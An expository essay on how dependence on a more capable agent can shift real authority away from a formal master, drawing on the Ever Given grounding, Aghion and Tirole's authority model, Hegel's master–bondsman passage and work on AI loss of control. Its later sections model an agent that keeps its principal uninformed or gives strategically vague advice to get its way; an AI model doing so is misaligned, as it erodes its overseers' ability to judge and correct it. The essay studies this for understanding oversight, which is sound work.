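# How dependence on a more capable servant can give the servant real authority

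## Formal command and real control

Delegation means leaving a task to someone else while keeping the right to say how it should be done. People delegate most readily to those who know more than they do, such as doctors, lawyers, civil servants and, increasingly, AI systems. But a master may come to depend so heavily on a servant that the servant in effect makes the decisions, even though the master keeps the right to command. Philosophers, economists and historians have each studied this problem in their own terms.

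Steering a large ship through narrow water shows the problem on a small scale. *Piloting Practices*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes the traditional marine pilot as an experienced mariner from outside the crew who comes aboard to supply local knowledge. Most port states require ships to take a pilot because mistakes near a port have consequences very quickly, according to an article published by the international pilots' association, IMPA (2021). The captain keeps command throughout and may overrule the pilot at any moment, but has little time to do so and knows the water less well than the pilot.

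On 23 March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal with canal pilots on the bridge, and blocked the waterway for six days. Panama investigated as the ship's flag state. Its report, the Panama Maritime Authority's *Grounding of MV Ever Given at Suez Canal Egypt* (2023), concluded that under the canal's own regulations the captain has command at all times and the pilots only advise, according to Marine Link. The captain said he stepped in at least twice when the ship was swinging fast under the pilot's hard-over helm orders and had the rudder centered, but the ship still ran aground, according to gCaptain's *Ever Given Report Faults Suez Canal Pilots in Grounding*. The pilots talked to each other in Arabic, so the bridge team could not tell what, if anything, worried them, according to findings quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Panama Issues Report Critical of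 SCA Pilots in Ever Given Grounding*. The captain could countermand a single helm order, but he had no practical way to overrule the pilotage as a whole, because that would have taken the pilots' knowledge of the canal.

An agent does a task on behalf of a principal; older writing calls them servant and master. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Real authority, also called de facto authority, is effective control over what is decided, with or without that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built the best-known model of how different people can hold the two. A principal depends on an agent to the extent that the principal would lose by ceasing to use the agent, and that loss is called the withdrawal cost. Drift is a gradual movement of real authority from principal to agent while formal authority stays with the principal. On a ship, real authority passes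 to the pilot within minutes when he boards and returns when he leaves. In a ministry or a royal household, the shift can take generations, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### A test of whether the master still directs

To test who holds real authority, one has to ask what would happen if the principal and the agent disagreed. Counting how often the principal overrules the agent is not enough, because a captain who never contradicts his pilots may be unable to, or may simply agree with them. Economists use the word congruence for how far the agent's preferred choice also serves the principal. Where congruence is high, a principal with full real authority and a principal with none look the same from outside. Accident reports have the opposite bias, since they cover only voyages on which something went wrong. Four questions help most in working out what would happen in a disagreement.

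A master's real control depends partly on whether he can form a contrary view. The container ship *Cosco Busan* struck the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in 2007 with a pilot aboard. *Pilot and Master Actions*, a set of slides by the US accident investigators, records that her captain had ten years' experience in the rank but only two weeks with the ship and crew, and was in San Francisco harbour for the first time. The slides also cite the international rule that a pilot's presence does not relieve the captain of his duties. A captain in that position can doubt the pilot, but he has little knowledge of the ship or harbour on which to base a contrary view.

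A master may have the right to give an order while the expectations of everyone involved discourage its use. A passage from a legal handbook by Hopkins, posted in the forum thread *Master / Pilot Relationship*, says that the pilot is only the captain's "adviser", but that courts tend to think the captain should follow the advice because of the pilot's local knowledge. A forum post is weak evidence on a point of law, but there is better evidence of what happens in practice. Britannia P&I's *Ship pilotage and intervention* (2024) reports that, in the insurer's own claims, incidents under pilotage often get worse because the captain intervenes late or not at all. Smirnov, himself a captain, argues in *Pilot–Master Interaction* (2026) that the division between advice and command is clear on paper but unclear on the bridge under pressure.

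For an order to be carried out, it has to reach people who will act on it, in time and with enough effect to matter. The captain of the *Ever Given* gave his orders, but the ship still ran aground. An order may also fail because the people who would carry it out answer to the agent, or because only the agent knows how to do it.

The power to dismiss a servant gives a master less control when using it would harm the master. A captain who sent the pilots away halfway through the Suez Canal, where pilotage is compulsory, would have to either continue in breach of the rules or stop and block the traffic behind him, so threatening to dismiss them would give him little leverage.

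The answers are matters of degree, and some failures are easier for the master to notice than others. A master who cannot do without the servant usually knows it and learns to avoid quarrels. But if the master can no longer form a view that differs from the servant's, he never wants to give a contrary order, so the other three questions never come up and he doesn't feel that he has lost anything.

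### What being in control means

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in general, not only a master's control over a servant. It argues that people who warn of losing control to AI seldom say what control is. Under its definition, someone is in control if they can choose goals that are plausibly within reach and would not come about anyway, and can then reliably bring them about. A goal here is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or the result of an honest lottery, because no player can reliably bring about a win.

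They separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach the goal, and they list what the two need between them:

- The entity must be able to set goals and to re-set them as circumstances or wishes change.
- The system needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it and intervening, over and over.
- The system needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year.
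- Where parts of the system pursue goals of their own, those goals must fit the larger one well enough.

The four-part test fits this scheme fairly well. Forming a contrary view corresponds to sensing and deciding, and getting an order carried out corresponds to intervention. Whether the master can cope with losing the servant depends on how much variety the master would have left. The second question, whether the master can give the order at all, matches a distinction Chin and colleagues draw between intrinsic variety, what a system can do, and effective variety, what it will actually do. A veto that nobody dares to use adds only to intrinsic variety.

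Under this framework, an entity can delegate work without losing control. A delivery company does not steer its trucks, and a shepherd with a good dog does not direct each sheep, but both can still be in control of what they care about. The paper treats control as a function: for a goal *g* and a system *s*, *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when the goal is plausible and the system has a good chance of reaching it. An entity is in control of *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some system *s* available to it. It can therefore be in control of one goal and not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. A captain who leaves the helm orders to a pilot may still decide where the ship goes and whether it enters the canal today, so a claim about control has to specify the level of the goal. Giving up control at a lower level may even be necessary to keep it at a higher one, as when managers let experts choose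 their own methods because the experts would do worse under instruction. The managers keep that higher-level control only while they base their decisions on something other than the experts' word.

A second consequence is less comfortable. People can lose control without anyone else gaining it. The paper's examples include courts that sink under AI-generated fake evidence, where no machine has taken charge of anything. The *Ever Given* fits too: the pilots had most of the real authority over the helm, and presumably none of them wanted the ship on the bank. Real authority is about whose decision takes effect, while control in this sense is about whether anyone gets what they were aiming at. Drift moves the former, and it may or may not destroy the latter. (The argument known as gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025, is that whole societies could lose influence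 over outcomes to AI by small steps.)

The definition cannot settle a close case by itself, because Chin and colleagues leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A master whose servant anticipates his every wish reliably achieves his goals, so on a casual reading he is in control. Whether he really is depends on what happens the first time he resets a goal and the servant thinks he is wrong.

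### How authority drifts

Real authority moves from principal to agent through information, indispensability and loss of skill. When a landowner leaves his accounts to a steward, the steward soon knows which tenants pay late and which fields lose money, and the landowner does not. This is an information asymmetry, meaning that the agent knows things relevant to the decision that the principal does not. It makes the steward hard to replace, because a newcomer would have to learn the estate from scratch and the landowner cannot tell a good candidate from a bad one. The steward is now indispensable, meaning that the landowner cannot replace or give up his services without unacceptable loss. A landowner who expects to have the steward for life has little reason to practise bookkeeping or have his heir taught it, so the skill lapses. Once he can no longer read a ledger properly, he learns less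 from looking at one, which widens the information asymmetry.

Control can shift this way even if the steward doesn't want power. He may be entirely honest, and his honesty probably speeds up the shift, since a landowner who caught him cheating would go back to checking the books. The landowner need not be lazy or stupid either. On any given evening, he has something better to do than the accounts. He loses control through many sensible choices, so looking for disloyalty in the steward is a poor way to detect the loss.

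The same point applies to AI. Chin and colleagues observe that much of the writing on loss of control is about takeover by capable systems with the wrong goals. Their own list of ways AI can weaken human control includes some quieter ones that involve no hostile AI. For example, people can lose decision-making skills after long use of an AI assistant, and organisations can cut staff on the false assumption that AI can replace them.

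The loop is only a tendency. A landowner who pays an outside auditor a modest fee once a year breaks it at the information step.

### Butler and Wiener

The worry that machines might come to rule in this way is older than the computer. Samuel Butler first tried out the idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an article he signed "Cellarius" in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that had destroyed most of its machines some five hundred years earlier, in a revolution set off by a learned treatise, "The Book of the Machines". The treatise argues that machines may not remain at their present low level of consciousness, given how fast they have advanced compared with animals and plants, and that it would be safer to stop them early. It also makes an argument close to the idea of drift, that the servant becomes the master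 by steps too small to notice, and adds that people could already not give up their machines without suffering terribly.

Butler also jokes about how hard it is to give up machines. In the civil war that followed the treatise, which is said to have killed half the population, the party that wanted to abolish machinery used every known improvement in the art of war and invented several new weapons. It is unclear how seriously he meant the treatise. In a later preface, which readers who cite him as a prophet tend not to mention, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and referred to the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

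The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took Butler as a prophet. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that Butler's machines had only power, whereas the machines of his own day also had some capacity for thinking and communication. As modest evidence, he cited programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He wrote that people might in principle be able to criticize what such machines did, but their criticism could come long after it was any use, because they might need far longer to understand what a machine was doing than the machine needed to do it.

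He compared the danger to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, a person with a working off switch can be able to stop the machine but unaware that the time to stop it has come. Under the four-part test, such a person can give the order and have it carried out, but does not meet the requirement of a contrary view.

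Wiener then drew a comparison with slavery. Cruelty aside, he thought slavery contradicted itself because an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, and "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He gives little argument for this, but one is easy to supply. A servant who sees that an order will defeat its own purpose can either obey, wasting his intelligence, or use it and depart from the order. The more he sees that his master misses, the more often he faces that choice. The word "complete" matters, though, because many servants are fairly clever and fairly obedient, and the argument doesn't establish how quickly obedience must decline as intelligence increases. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, a later book quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he warned that the future would be no "comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance, and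 that help from machines would make heavy demands on human honesty and intelligence.

His only historical support is one sentence, in which he wrote that the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. That may well be true, but he is guessing, as "must have" shows, and he names no such slave or master.

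## Hegel's master and bondsman

Wiener only guessed that clever slaves had dominated their owners. A century and a half earlier, in a passage of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had argued that a man who wins complete power over another finds that it is not what he wanted. Hegel does not say that servants end up ruling their masters, though people often cite the passage for that idea.

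In the book, Hegel goes through one way of understanding oneself and the world after another, and tries to show that each fails by its own standard. Master and bondsman appear early, in paragraphs 178 to 196, where he moves from awareness of objects to awareness of oneself. Most people know the passage as the "master–slave dialectic". A dialectic is a development in which a position turns into its opposite through its own logic. *The roots of Hegel's "master-slave relationship" (2007)* points out that Hegel's word for the "slave", *Knecht*, means a servant or footman.

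### How the master wins, and what he gets

Hegel starts from the claim that a person is fully self-conscious only if another self-conscious being acknowledges them as one. He calls this recognition, and it must be mutual: "Action from one side only would be useless" (English text in Blunden, 2007, *Hegel and the Master-Servant Dialectic*).

Two such beings meet, and neither has yet recognised the other. Each is sure of itself but has nothing outside itself to confirm this. Each tries to prove that it is more than a living body by risking its life, so they fight to the death. But a winner who kills his opponent gets no recognition, because a dead opponent cannot recognise anyone.

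In the next stage, one of them discovers that he values his life as much as his standing, and he submits to stay alive. The French philosopher Alain Badiou, in *Hegel's Master and Slave* (2017), objects that Hegel never explains why one gives way and the other does not. Since the two start out exactly alike, both might accept the risk of death or both might refuse it. The objection weakens Hegel's attempt to derive domination solely from the meeting of two minds, but it does less damage to his account of life after the surrender.

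The master can now have things without working on them. If he wants dinner, the bondsman grows it and cooks it. Soil, wood and meat have properties of their own that resist whoever works on them. Hegel calls this the independence of the thing, and the master leaves the bondsman to deal with it. The master encounters the thing only when it is ready to use, and simply enjoys it. Hegel adds that what the bondsman does is properly the master's own action. Blunden illustrates this by saying that Hadrian built Hadrian's Wall.

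The bondsman recognises the master, but the recognition is "one-sided and unequal". The master wanted an independent being to confirm his own independence, but by winning he made the only candidate dependent on him. Blunden compares the master to a torturer who realises that the victim has told him only what he wanted to hear. In practice, a master can also learn little from a servant who is afraid to disagree.

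### What the bondsman gains

In Hegel's account, the bondsman has feared for his whole existence, and this fear has unsettled everything that was fixed in him. He puts his own wants aside every day to serve the master. His work is "desire restrained and checked", because he shapes things that he may not consume. The master's enjoyment ends with the meal, but a table the bondsman has made lasts, and he can see his own thought in it. He discovers that he has a mind of his own through work that seemed to follow only someone else's ideas.

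Skill alone is not enough for this. Hegel says that if someone shapes things without ever having felt that absolute fear, his independence is mere stubbornness and his skill is "a piece of cleverness which has mastery within a certain range". In *Hegel's Master-Slave Dialectic and a Myth of Marxology*, Arthur (1983) finds the requirement arbitrary because Hegel seems to assume that everyone must have their will broken by an outside power before they can be rationally free.

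The bondsman comes to understand himself differently, but he never takes command. He doesn't rebel or bargain, and nothing in the passage stops the master from giving orders. As Arthur notes, the next stage in the book is Stoicism, a freedom found in thinking, which Hegel regards as compatible with any social position. The passage therefore describes no transfer of either formal or real authority.

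The more dramatic version owes much to Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. He published an annotated translation of the passage in 1939, and his lectures came out as a book in 1947. Kojève put the passage at the centre of the *Phenomenology*. In his partly Marxist reading, the idle master is at a dead end, while the slaves who work make history and eventually free themselves. According to Blunden's *Honneth’s "Struggle for Recognition"* (2003), the struggle for recognition was a relatively forgotten theme before Kojève popularised it. Arthur objects that about six hundred pages of the *Phenomenology* come after the passage. He also points out that Marx, whom many suppose it inspired, never mentions it in his long critique of the book in 1844.

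### Dependence, dissatisfaction and power

The claim that the master becomes the slave can mean that the master depends on the servant, that the master is unsatisfied, or that the servant gains power. Hegel argues that the master is dependent and unsatisfied. Later readers added the idea that the servant gains power over the master.

Each of these can be true without the others. A plantation owner who lives off the labour of hundreds of people depends on them heavily, but he may be happy with the arrangement, and any one of them has almost no power over him because he can punish and replace them. A king may be sick of flattery even though he could manage without his flatterers. The landowner with the trusted steward may be content for life while he loses control of his estate, so dissatisfaction is a poor warning sign of that loss.

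Dependence gives the servant power only under further conditions, such as when the servant is indispensable or knows things the master doesn't. The servant can also depend on the master. In the *System of Ethical Life*, a draft of 1802–3, Hegel described a master who owns a surplus of what people need to live and a servant who lacks it. That servant needs the master at least as much as the master needs him.

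### Coeckelbergh's tragedy of the master

The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh applied Hegel's argument to machines in *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015). He argues that the main problem is that humans remain masters, and that automation threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated and automated. This is his answer to the long-standing warning that robots and AI will enslave humans.

In Coeckelbergh's account, masters are vulnerable because they depend heavily on the technology. They are alienated because the machine has taken the bondsman's place between them and the material world, so they deal with that world only at a distance. The word "automated" refers to what happens to people themselves. Coeckelbergh also discussed this subject, along with alienation from reality, in an interview for Philosophical Disquisitions, *Episode 21 Mark Coeckelbergh on Robots* (2017). These harms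 don't require the machine to want anything or to rule anyone, and the master suffers them while still in charge.

Coeckelbergh defines work as mixing one's labour with nature, so a master who only monitors and supervises a machine is not working, even if keeping the automation running seems like a job. Repairing the machine does count as work, and it gives the master practical know-how. Using a machine as a tool also keeps the master in some contact with the work. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot is less distant from the work than someone who delegates it entirely, though still highly dependent on the equipment. By the same reasoning, a programmer who corrects code written by an AI system keeps more contact with the work than one who only checks that the program runs.

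The argument depends heavily on its definition of work. Some supervision takes great skill, and not counting it as work doesn't show that supervisors lose the ability to direct. Whether they do is an empirical question, and evidence on how skills decline when people stop using them bears on it more directly than Hegel does.

In the second half of the article, Coeckelbergh questions talk of slavery and objects to what both the old warning and his own argument assume about how people relate to technology. David Gunkel goes further in a 2023 chapter (abstract reprinted in barnoldlaw, 2023), attacking proposals to treat robots as slaves as "Slavery 2.0". Coeckelbergh still sees one use for the language, which is to draw attention to relations between humans, especially to power and unemployment. When a firm replaces its clerks with payroll software, the software gains nothing, but the clerks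 lose their jobs and the software vendor may gain power over the firm.

### A master who only wants the work

Joe Saunders, a philosopher at Durham University, argues in *What's Wrong with the Master* (2025) that Hegel does less than people think to show that mastery defeats itself. Saunders gave the paper to the Aristotelian Society in London, which has since published it in its *Proceedings*.

Saunders begins by examining the word "depends". Stephen Houlgate, a leading commentator on Hegel, says that mastery depends for its existence on the slave, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. Saunders agrees but finds this trivial. A man who throws litter into a neighbour's garden depends on the neighbour in the same sense, and pointing this out to him would achieve nothing. Saunders then gives the Hegelian reply that the master also lives off the slave's work, which is a more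 substantial dependence. Even so, he suggests, the master might survive if the slave stopped working, since he may be able to do the work himself and merely prefer not to.

That last point depends on how much the master would lose if the servant stopped serving, and that loss can grow as the master's skill lapses. A master who at first only preferred to use the servant can then come to depend on the servant in the strong sense.

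Saunders takes his next objection from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Fanon wrote that the colonial master, unlike Hegel's, laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work from him, not recognition. In 1990 the philosopher Allen Wood made the related point that dominating others makes a master freer in the ordinary sense, because it adds to what he can do and removes obstacles to getting what he wants. Wood also imagined a community of masters, a privileged race or class whose members recognise each other and treat everyone else as nonpersons. They would get from one another the recognition that Hegel says a slave cannot give.

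Hegel's defenders have several replies:

- The members of such a community are still not absolutely independent, since they rely on their slaves and on each other. Saunders accepts this, but most people who dominate others never wanted absolute independence.
- The passage comes early in a long book and may be meant only to dispose of one immature form of self-consciousness. That rescues Hegel by making his result much smaller.
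- Wood suggests that a master who wants to dominate has an inadequate conception of himself as a human being. Saunders answers that such a man may be a poor example of a human but an excellent example of a bully, and that the reason to prefer being human has to be a moral one.
- In a 2024 paper Thakkar denies that the argument is about the master's feelings at all. Without mutual recognition, he argues, the master cannot be an authority for the slave, however secure he feels.

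Thakkar's reply is the most relevant to questions of control. He argues that a master has no authority over a slave if only other masters acknowledge his right to command, even if he can force the slave to obey. But he says a Hegelian must then show that people have reason to value the kind of authority that requires mutual recognition. Saunders agrees, and thinks this moves the discussion from whether mastery is self-defeating to whether it is wrong. He thinks it is wrong because it fails to respect others as rational agents, whether or not it also disappoints the master.

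Cunniff, in a recent article in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, rejects both of the usual readings, which focus on frustrated recognition and on dependence. On his account, Hegel's master wants complete control over what Aristotle called a living tool. He makes mastery itself his highest aim, so he ends up giving absolute value to a possession that he despises as a mere means, rather like King Midas. This reading applies even if the master doesn't care what the slave thinks of him, but only if he values mastery for its own sake. Fanon's master, who just wants the work done, doesn't obviously do that.

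These objections are strong against the claim that the master must be unsatisfied, but they do little to weaken the claim that he depends on the servant, because a master who has no interest in recognition still needs the servant's work.

### What carries over to AI

The step that carries over best is the master's loss of contact with the work. It requires only that one party does the work and the other uses the result, so it applies whether or not the servant has a mind. Someone who asks an AI system to summarise a contract avoids working through its difficulties, as Hegel's master does with the things he consumes. Working through them might have shown the user that two clauses conflict, and without that experience the user has less to go on if they need to form a contrary view. But most people wear clothes they could not make, and this does not give weavers control over them. Losing contact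 with the work threatens the master's control only where he still has to judge or direct what the servant does.

The claim about dissatisfaction is weaker. It requires that users want recognition from AI and that AI can give it. Presumably most users, like Fanon's master, want work instead. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, a chapter by Nolen Gertz, argues that a technological object can fill the role of Hegel's "other", and points to soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. This is good evidence of how people treat machines, but recognition in Hegel's sense also requires the machine to recognise the person. It is unsettled whether any AI system is self-conscious and so able to do this.

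Peter Wolfendale's version of the argument avoids this problem. According to (Roughly) Daily's summary, he thinks machines that made all our meaningful choices without being autonomous themselves would cut us off from the communities in which people recognise one another. That would damage relations between humans, whatever the machine is like inside. Wood's community of masters suggests a less gloomy outcome, in which people leave the work to machines and go on recognising each other as before. Which is more likely depends on how much human recognition comes from doing things together, and we cannot tell that from Hegel's passage, which has only one master and one bondsman.

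The bondsman's side of the story is the hardest to apply to AI systems. He submits because he fears death, and he comes to know himself through what he makes. It is unsettled whether an AI system can fear anything or be aware of itself in its work, but it can be more skilled than its user without either. Hegel thought little of skill by itself because he was asking what makes someone free. A servant can have real authority without being free in that sense. The canal pilots on the *Ever Given* held most of the real authority over the helm, though they had mastery only within a certain range.

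## How an uninformed master comes to approve what the servant proposes

Hegel does not ask how a master who has stopped doing the work decides which orders to give. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, address this question for superiors and their subordinates. In their model, a principal can always overrule her agent, but she often approves whatever he proposes because she doesn't know enough to choose better. They build on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that officials' knowledge could let them control an organisation they did not own.

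### The model

Suppose a chief executive (the principal) has a division manager (the agent) who looks for projects for her to approve. There are at least three possible projects, and at first neither person can tell them apart. Each project would bring her some profit and him some private benefit, such as a better career, perks or less work, though either amount can be negative. Doing nothing brings both of them zero. For each person, at least one project is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

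The master's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the servant's is worth *b* to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets α*B* on average, where α, the congruence between them, is more than 0 and at most 1. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, one that benefits her and one that benefits him, and α is the chance that they are the same project. Similarly, β measures congruence from his side, so he gets β*b* if her favourite goes ahead.

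Both then decide how hard to study the projects. She learns all the payoffs with probability *E*, he learns them with probability *e*, and otherwise each learns nothing. The effort of studying lowers her payoff by g_P(E) and his by g_A(e), and each further increase in the probability of learning takes more effort than the last. In the basic version his wage is fixed, so she cannot use money to influence him.

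If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and has no need of his advice. If she is uninformed and he brings a proposal, she can refuse it and get zero, choose blindly and expect a loss, or approve it and expect α*B*. Since α is above zero, approving is best. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and say that the agent then has real authority, although she keeps the formal authority. Her overall payoff is

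EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed, the second those in which she approves his proposal, and the third is the cost of her study. Each of them studies up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The right-hand sides are the marginal costs of slightly raising the chance of being informed. In the first equation, successful study gives her *B*, but she would have had α*eB* anyway by approving what he brought her. The more often he finds something and the better it suits her, the less her own study adds. In the second equation, his study benefits him only when she is uninformed, because otherwise she chooses the project herself. So if he becomes better at finding projects, she studies less and overrules him less often, which leads him to study more.

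It is sensible here for an uninformed principal to approve whatever the manager proposes only because of two assumptions. The first is that a manager who has learned nothing admits it, since he too would lose from a blind choice. The second is that his favourite project is, on average, good for her. Aghion and Tirole also consider what happens if one of the projects would lose her money. If she can verify what he tells her, she can then use her formal authority even while uninformed, by refusing approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. He still chooses among the remaining projects.

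### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let *B* = *b* = 1, and let study reduce the principal's payoff by *cE*²/2 and the agent's by *ke*²/2. A high *c* means she finds the work hard to judge, and a low *k* means he is good at it. The two equations become *E* = (1 − α*e*)/*c* and *e* = (1 − *E*)/*k*.

When α = 0.5, *c* = 2 and *k* = 2, solving the equations together gives *E* = 3/7 and *e* = 2/7. The master chooses the project herself 43% of the time and approves one of the servant's 16% of the time (4/7 × 2/7). Otherwise, no project is carried out. The servant's proposals therefore make up 28% of the projects carried out. The master's payoff is 0.33.

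| Situation | α | *c* | *k* | *E* | *e* | Agent's share of projects | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.33 |
| More capable agent | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 57% | 0.44 |
| Her skill then lapses | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 84% | 0.47 |
| Interests then diverge | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Interests diverge, but she kept her skill | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 37% | 0.28 |

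A more capable manager makes her better off, and she responds by studying less. She gains again when her skill lapses, because the manager then expects to have his way more often and works harder, and she gets half the value of anything extra he finds. If β is also 0.5, his payoff rises too, from 0.39 to 0.44, so neither of them has reason to complain about her lost skill.

Losing the skill hurts her only when their interests diverge. Once α falls to 0.1, she studies harder, but studying now takes her so much effort that she gets only 0.18. With her old skill she would have got 0.28.

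The master gains from losing skill only if the agent works harder when it is overruled less. An AI system presumably works just as hard however often its user overrules it. If the agent's *e* stays at 0.67, her lapse immediately lowers her payoff from 0.44 to 0.39. But the loss can be too small to notice, because with *e* fixed, her own study adds (1 − α*e*)²/2*c* to her payoff, which is close to zero when the agent is both very capable and closely congruent. At α = 0.9 and *e* = 0.95, doubling *c* lowers her payoff of 0.86 by less than 0.003. If α then drops to 0.1, the same lapse lowers her payoff by about 0.10, a third of what it would otherwise have been.

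The model does not explain why *c* rises. The example simply assumes that it does.

### Overload, urgency and several superiors

A principal who keeps all her skill can still have too little time to use it. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior with several subordinates, whose burden of study depends on the total attention she gives them. In the example above, adding a second capable manager reduces the attention each receives by as much as doubling *c* would. She then approves as much as the principal whose skill had lapsed, and 84% of the projects carried out in each division are the manager's choice.

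They also find that the best-run firm is always overloaded, meaning that one more employee would lower profits if everyone else behaved as before. The owner hires more people than she can supervise because subordinates show more initiative when they know she is too busy to interfere. She couldn't get the same effect by promising not to check on them, because nobody would believe her.

Urgency also favours the agent. In one version of the model, the principal can study a proposal only after it arrives, and she loses the project's profits while she does so. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops studying and approves it. If her interests and the agent's are aligned closely enough (a high α), she approves it without studying it at all. An agent whose proposal doesn't suit her may therefore want to submit it late. She could learn to treat lateness as a warning, although Aghion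 and Tirole only sketch this possibility. A ship's captain in a canal has even less time to check a pilot's instructions.

Having several superiors can increase or reduce the agent's real authority. When owners share the profit equally, each gains only a fraction of what her own study brings in and hopes that someone else will do it. With quadratic costs like those in the example, this makes it less likely that any owner is informed than if there were only one, so the agent gains real authority. If the cost of study rises very steeply for each person, the benefit of having more people checking can outweigh this effect. When the superiors want different things, the agent may be able to play them off against each other, but they also have more reason to check for themselves and to veto.

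Paying the agent for results also increases his real authority, because he works harder and the principal has less reason to check. The paper cites the business historian Alfred Chandler's observation that General Electric's head office in the 1980s ran mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where it was harder to tie pay to results. This kind of real authority needn't worry the principal much, because if the bonus is large enough, the agent always proposes what she would have chosen.

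A superior who deals with many subordinates may also build a reputation for stepping in only when a matter is important to her. To encourage initiative, she may approve a small proposal that she knows isn't the best one for her. This looks like rubber-stamping from outside, even though she had the knowledge and the power to reject the proposal.

The paper does not test any of this systematically. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions, or finding out whose favour people seek in the organisation. They warn that a count of how often superiors overrule subordinates needs correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal.

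### When a subordinate keeps quiet

So far the agent has done nothing to keep his superior ignorant. But suppose he already knows something that would make her study easier, such as which projects are worth considering. Would he tell her?

If the master becomes informed, she picks her favourite and the servant gets β*b*. If she stays uninformed, he gets his own favourite whenever he has found it, which is worth *eb* to him on average. He therefore gains from making her slightly more likely to become informed only if β is greater than *e*, and otherwise does better to keep quiet.

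In the worked example with β = 0.5, the less capable manager has *e* = 0.29 and is glad to help with the principal's study, because he often finds nothing and would rather have her favourite than no project. The more capable manager has *e* = 0.67 and loses if her study becomes slightly easier. He has the same motives and interests, but he is good enough at the work to benefit from her ignorance, which is bad for a principal who relies on her agent to keep her informed.

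An agent who holds the formal authority himself has no such reason for silence, because the principal can't overrule him. If he finds nothing, she may find something he can use. A principal who keeps the right to overrule in order to stay in control can therefore end up knowing less. But when their interests are closely aligned and telling her things takes the agent some effort, keeping that right can encourage him to communicate.

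### Advice that grows vaguer

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent either proposes a project or admits that he has none. Much real advice concerns matters of degree, such as how much to spend or how long to wait, and an adviser can overstate or understate the amount. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an expert who knows a number that matters to a decision and sends a message to a less informed person, who then decides. They show that the expert in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true value. If the two settle on the most informative arrangement, the decision-maker does better the closer their preferences are.

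To see why, suppose the right budget for a division is somewhere between 0 and 100 million dollars, with every figure equally likely, and only the manager knows it. He always wants 10 million more than is right for the firm. He and his boss each want the budget to be close to their own ideal figure, and each one's loss grows with the square of the distance from that figure.

He cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the chief executive believed him, he would add 10 million, and if she subtracted 10 million to correct for that, he would add 20 million. But he can credibly say "low" or "high" if both understand that "low" means below 30 million and "high" means above it. She then grants 15 million for "low", the middle of that range, and 65 million for "high". If the right figure is exactly 30 million, he would like 40 million, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He prefers 15 million when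 the right figure is below 30 million and 65 million when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

If he wanted only 5 million extra, he could credibly use three intervals, divided at about 13 and 47 million. If he wanted 25 million extra or more, she would learn nothing from what he said.

In this example, the chief executive knows the manager's bias and allows for it, so on average she grants 50 million, the right amount, rather than the larger budget he wants. His bias still hurts them both because it makes her decisions less precise. She can correct for it only because she knows how large it is. A principal who thinks the adviser is neutral would accept a skewed figure as accurate.

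### Handing over the decision

If advice loses so much information, the chief executive might do better to let the manager set the budget himself. He would always overspend by 10 million, which gives her a loss of 100 on the squared measure. If she decides after hearing "low" or "high", her loss averages about 308. With these numbers, handing over the decision beats asking for advice until his bias reaches about 29 million. Beyond that, she should ignore him and grant 50 million every time.

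Dessein (2002) generalizes this result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask for his advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. So the less she knows, the more bias she should accept in the agent. In some cases she does best to give control to an intermediary.

He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless their preferences are extremely far apart. One likely reason is that an agent who fears a veto proposes what will get through, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes that delegation is generally better in such cases and gives a model in which it is not. The case against vetoes therefore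 depends on the details of the model, and these papers don't settle whether a particular master should give hers up.

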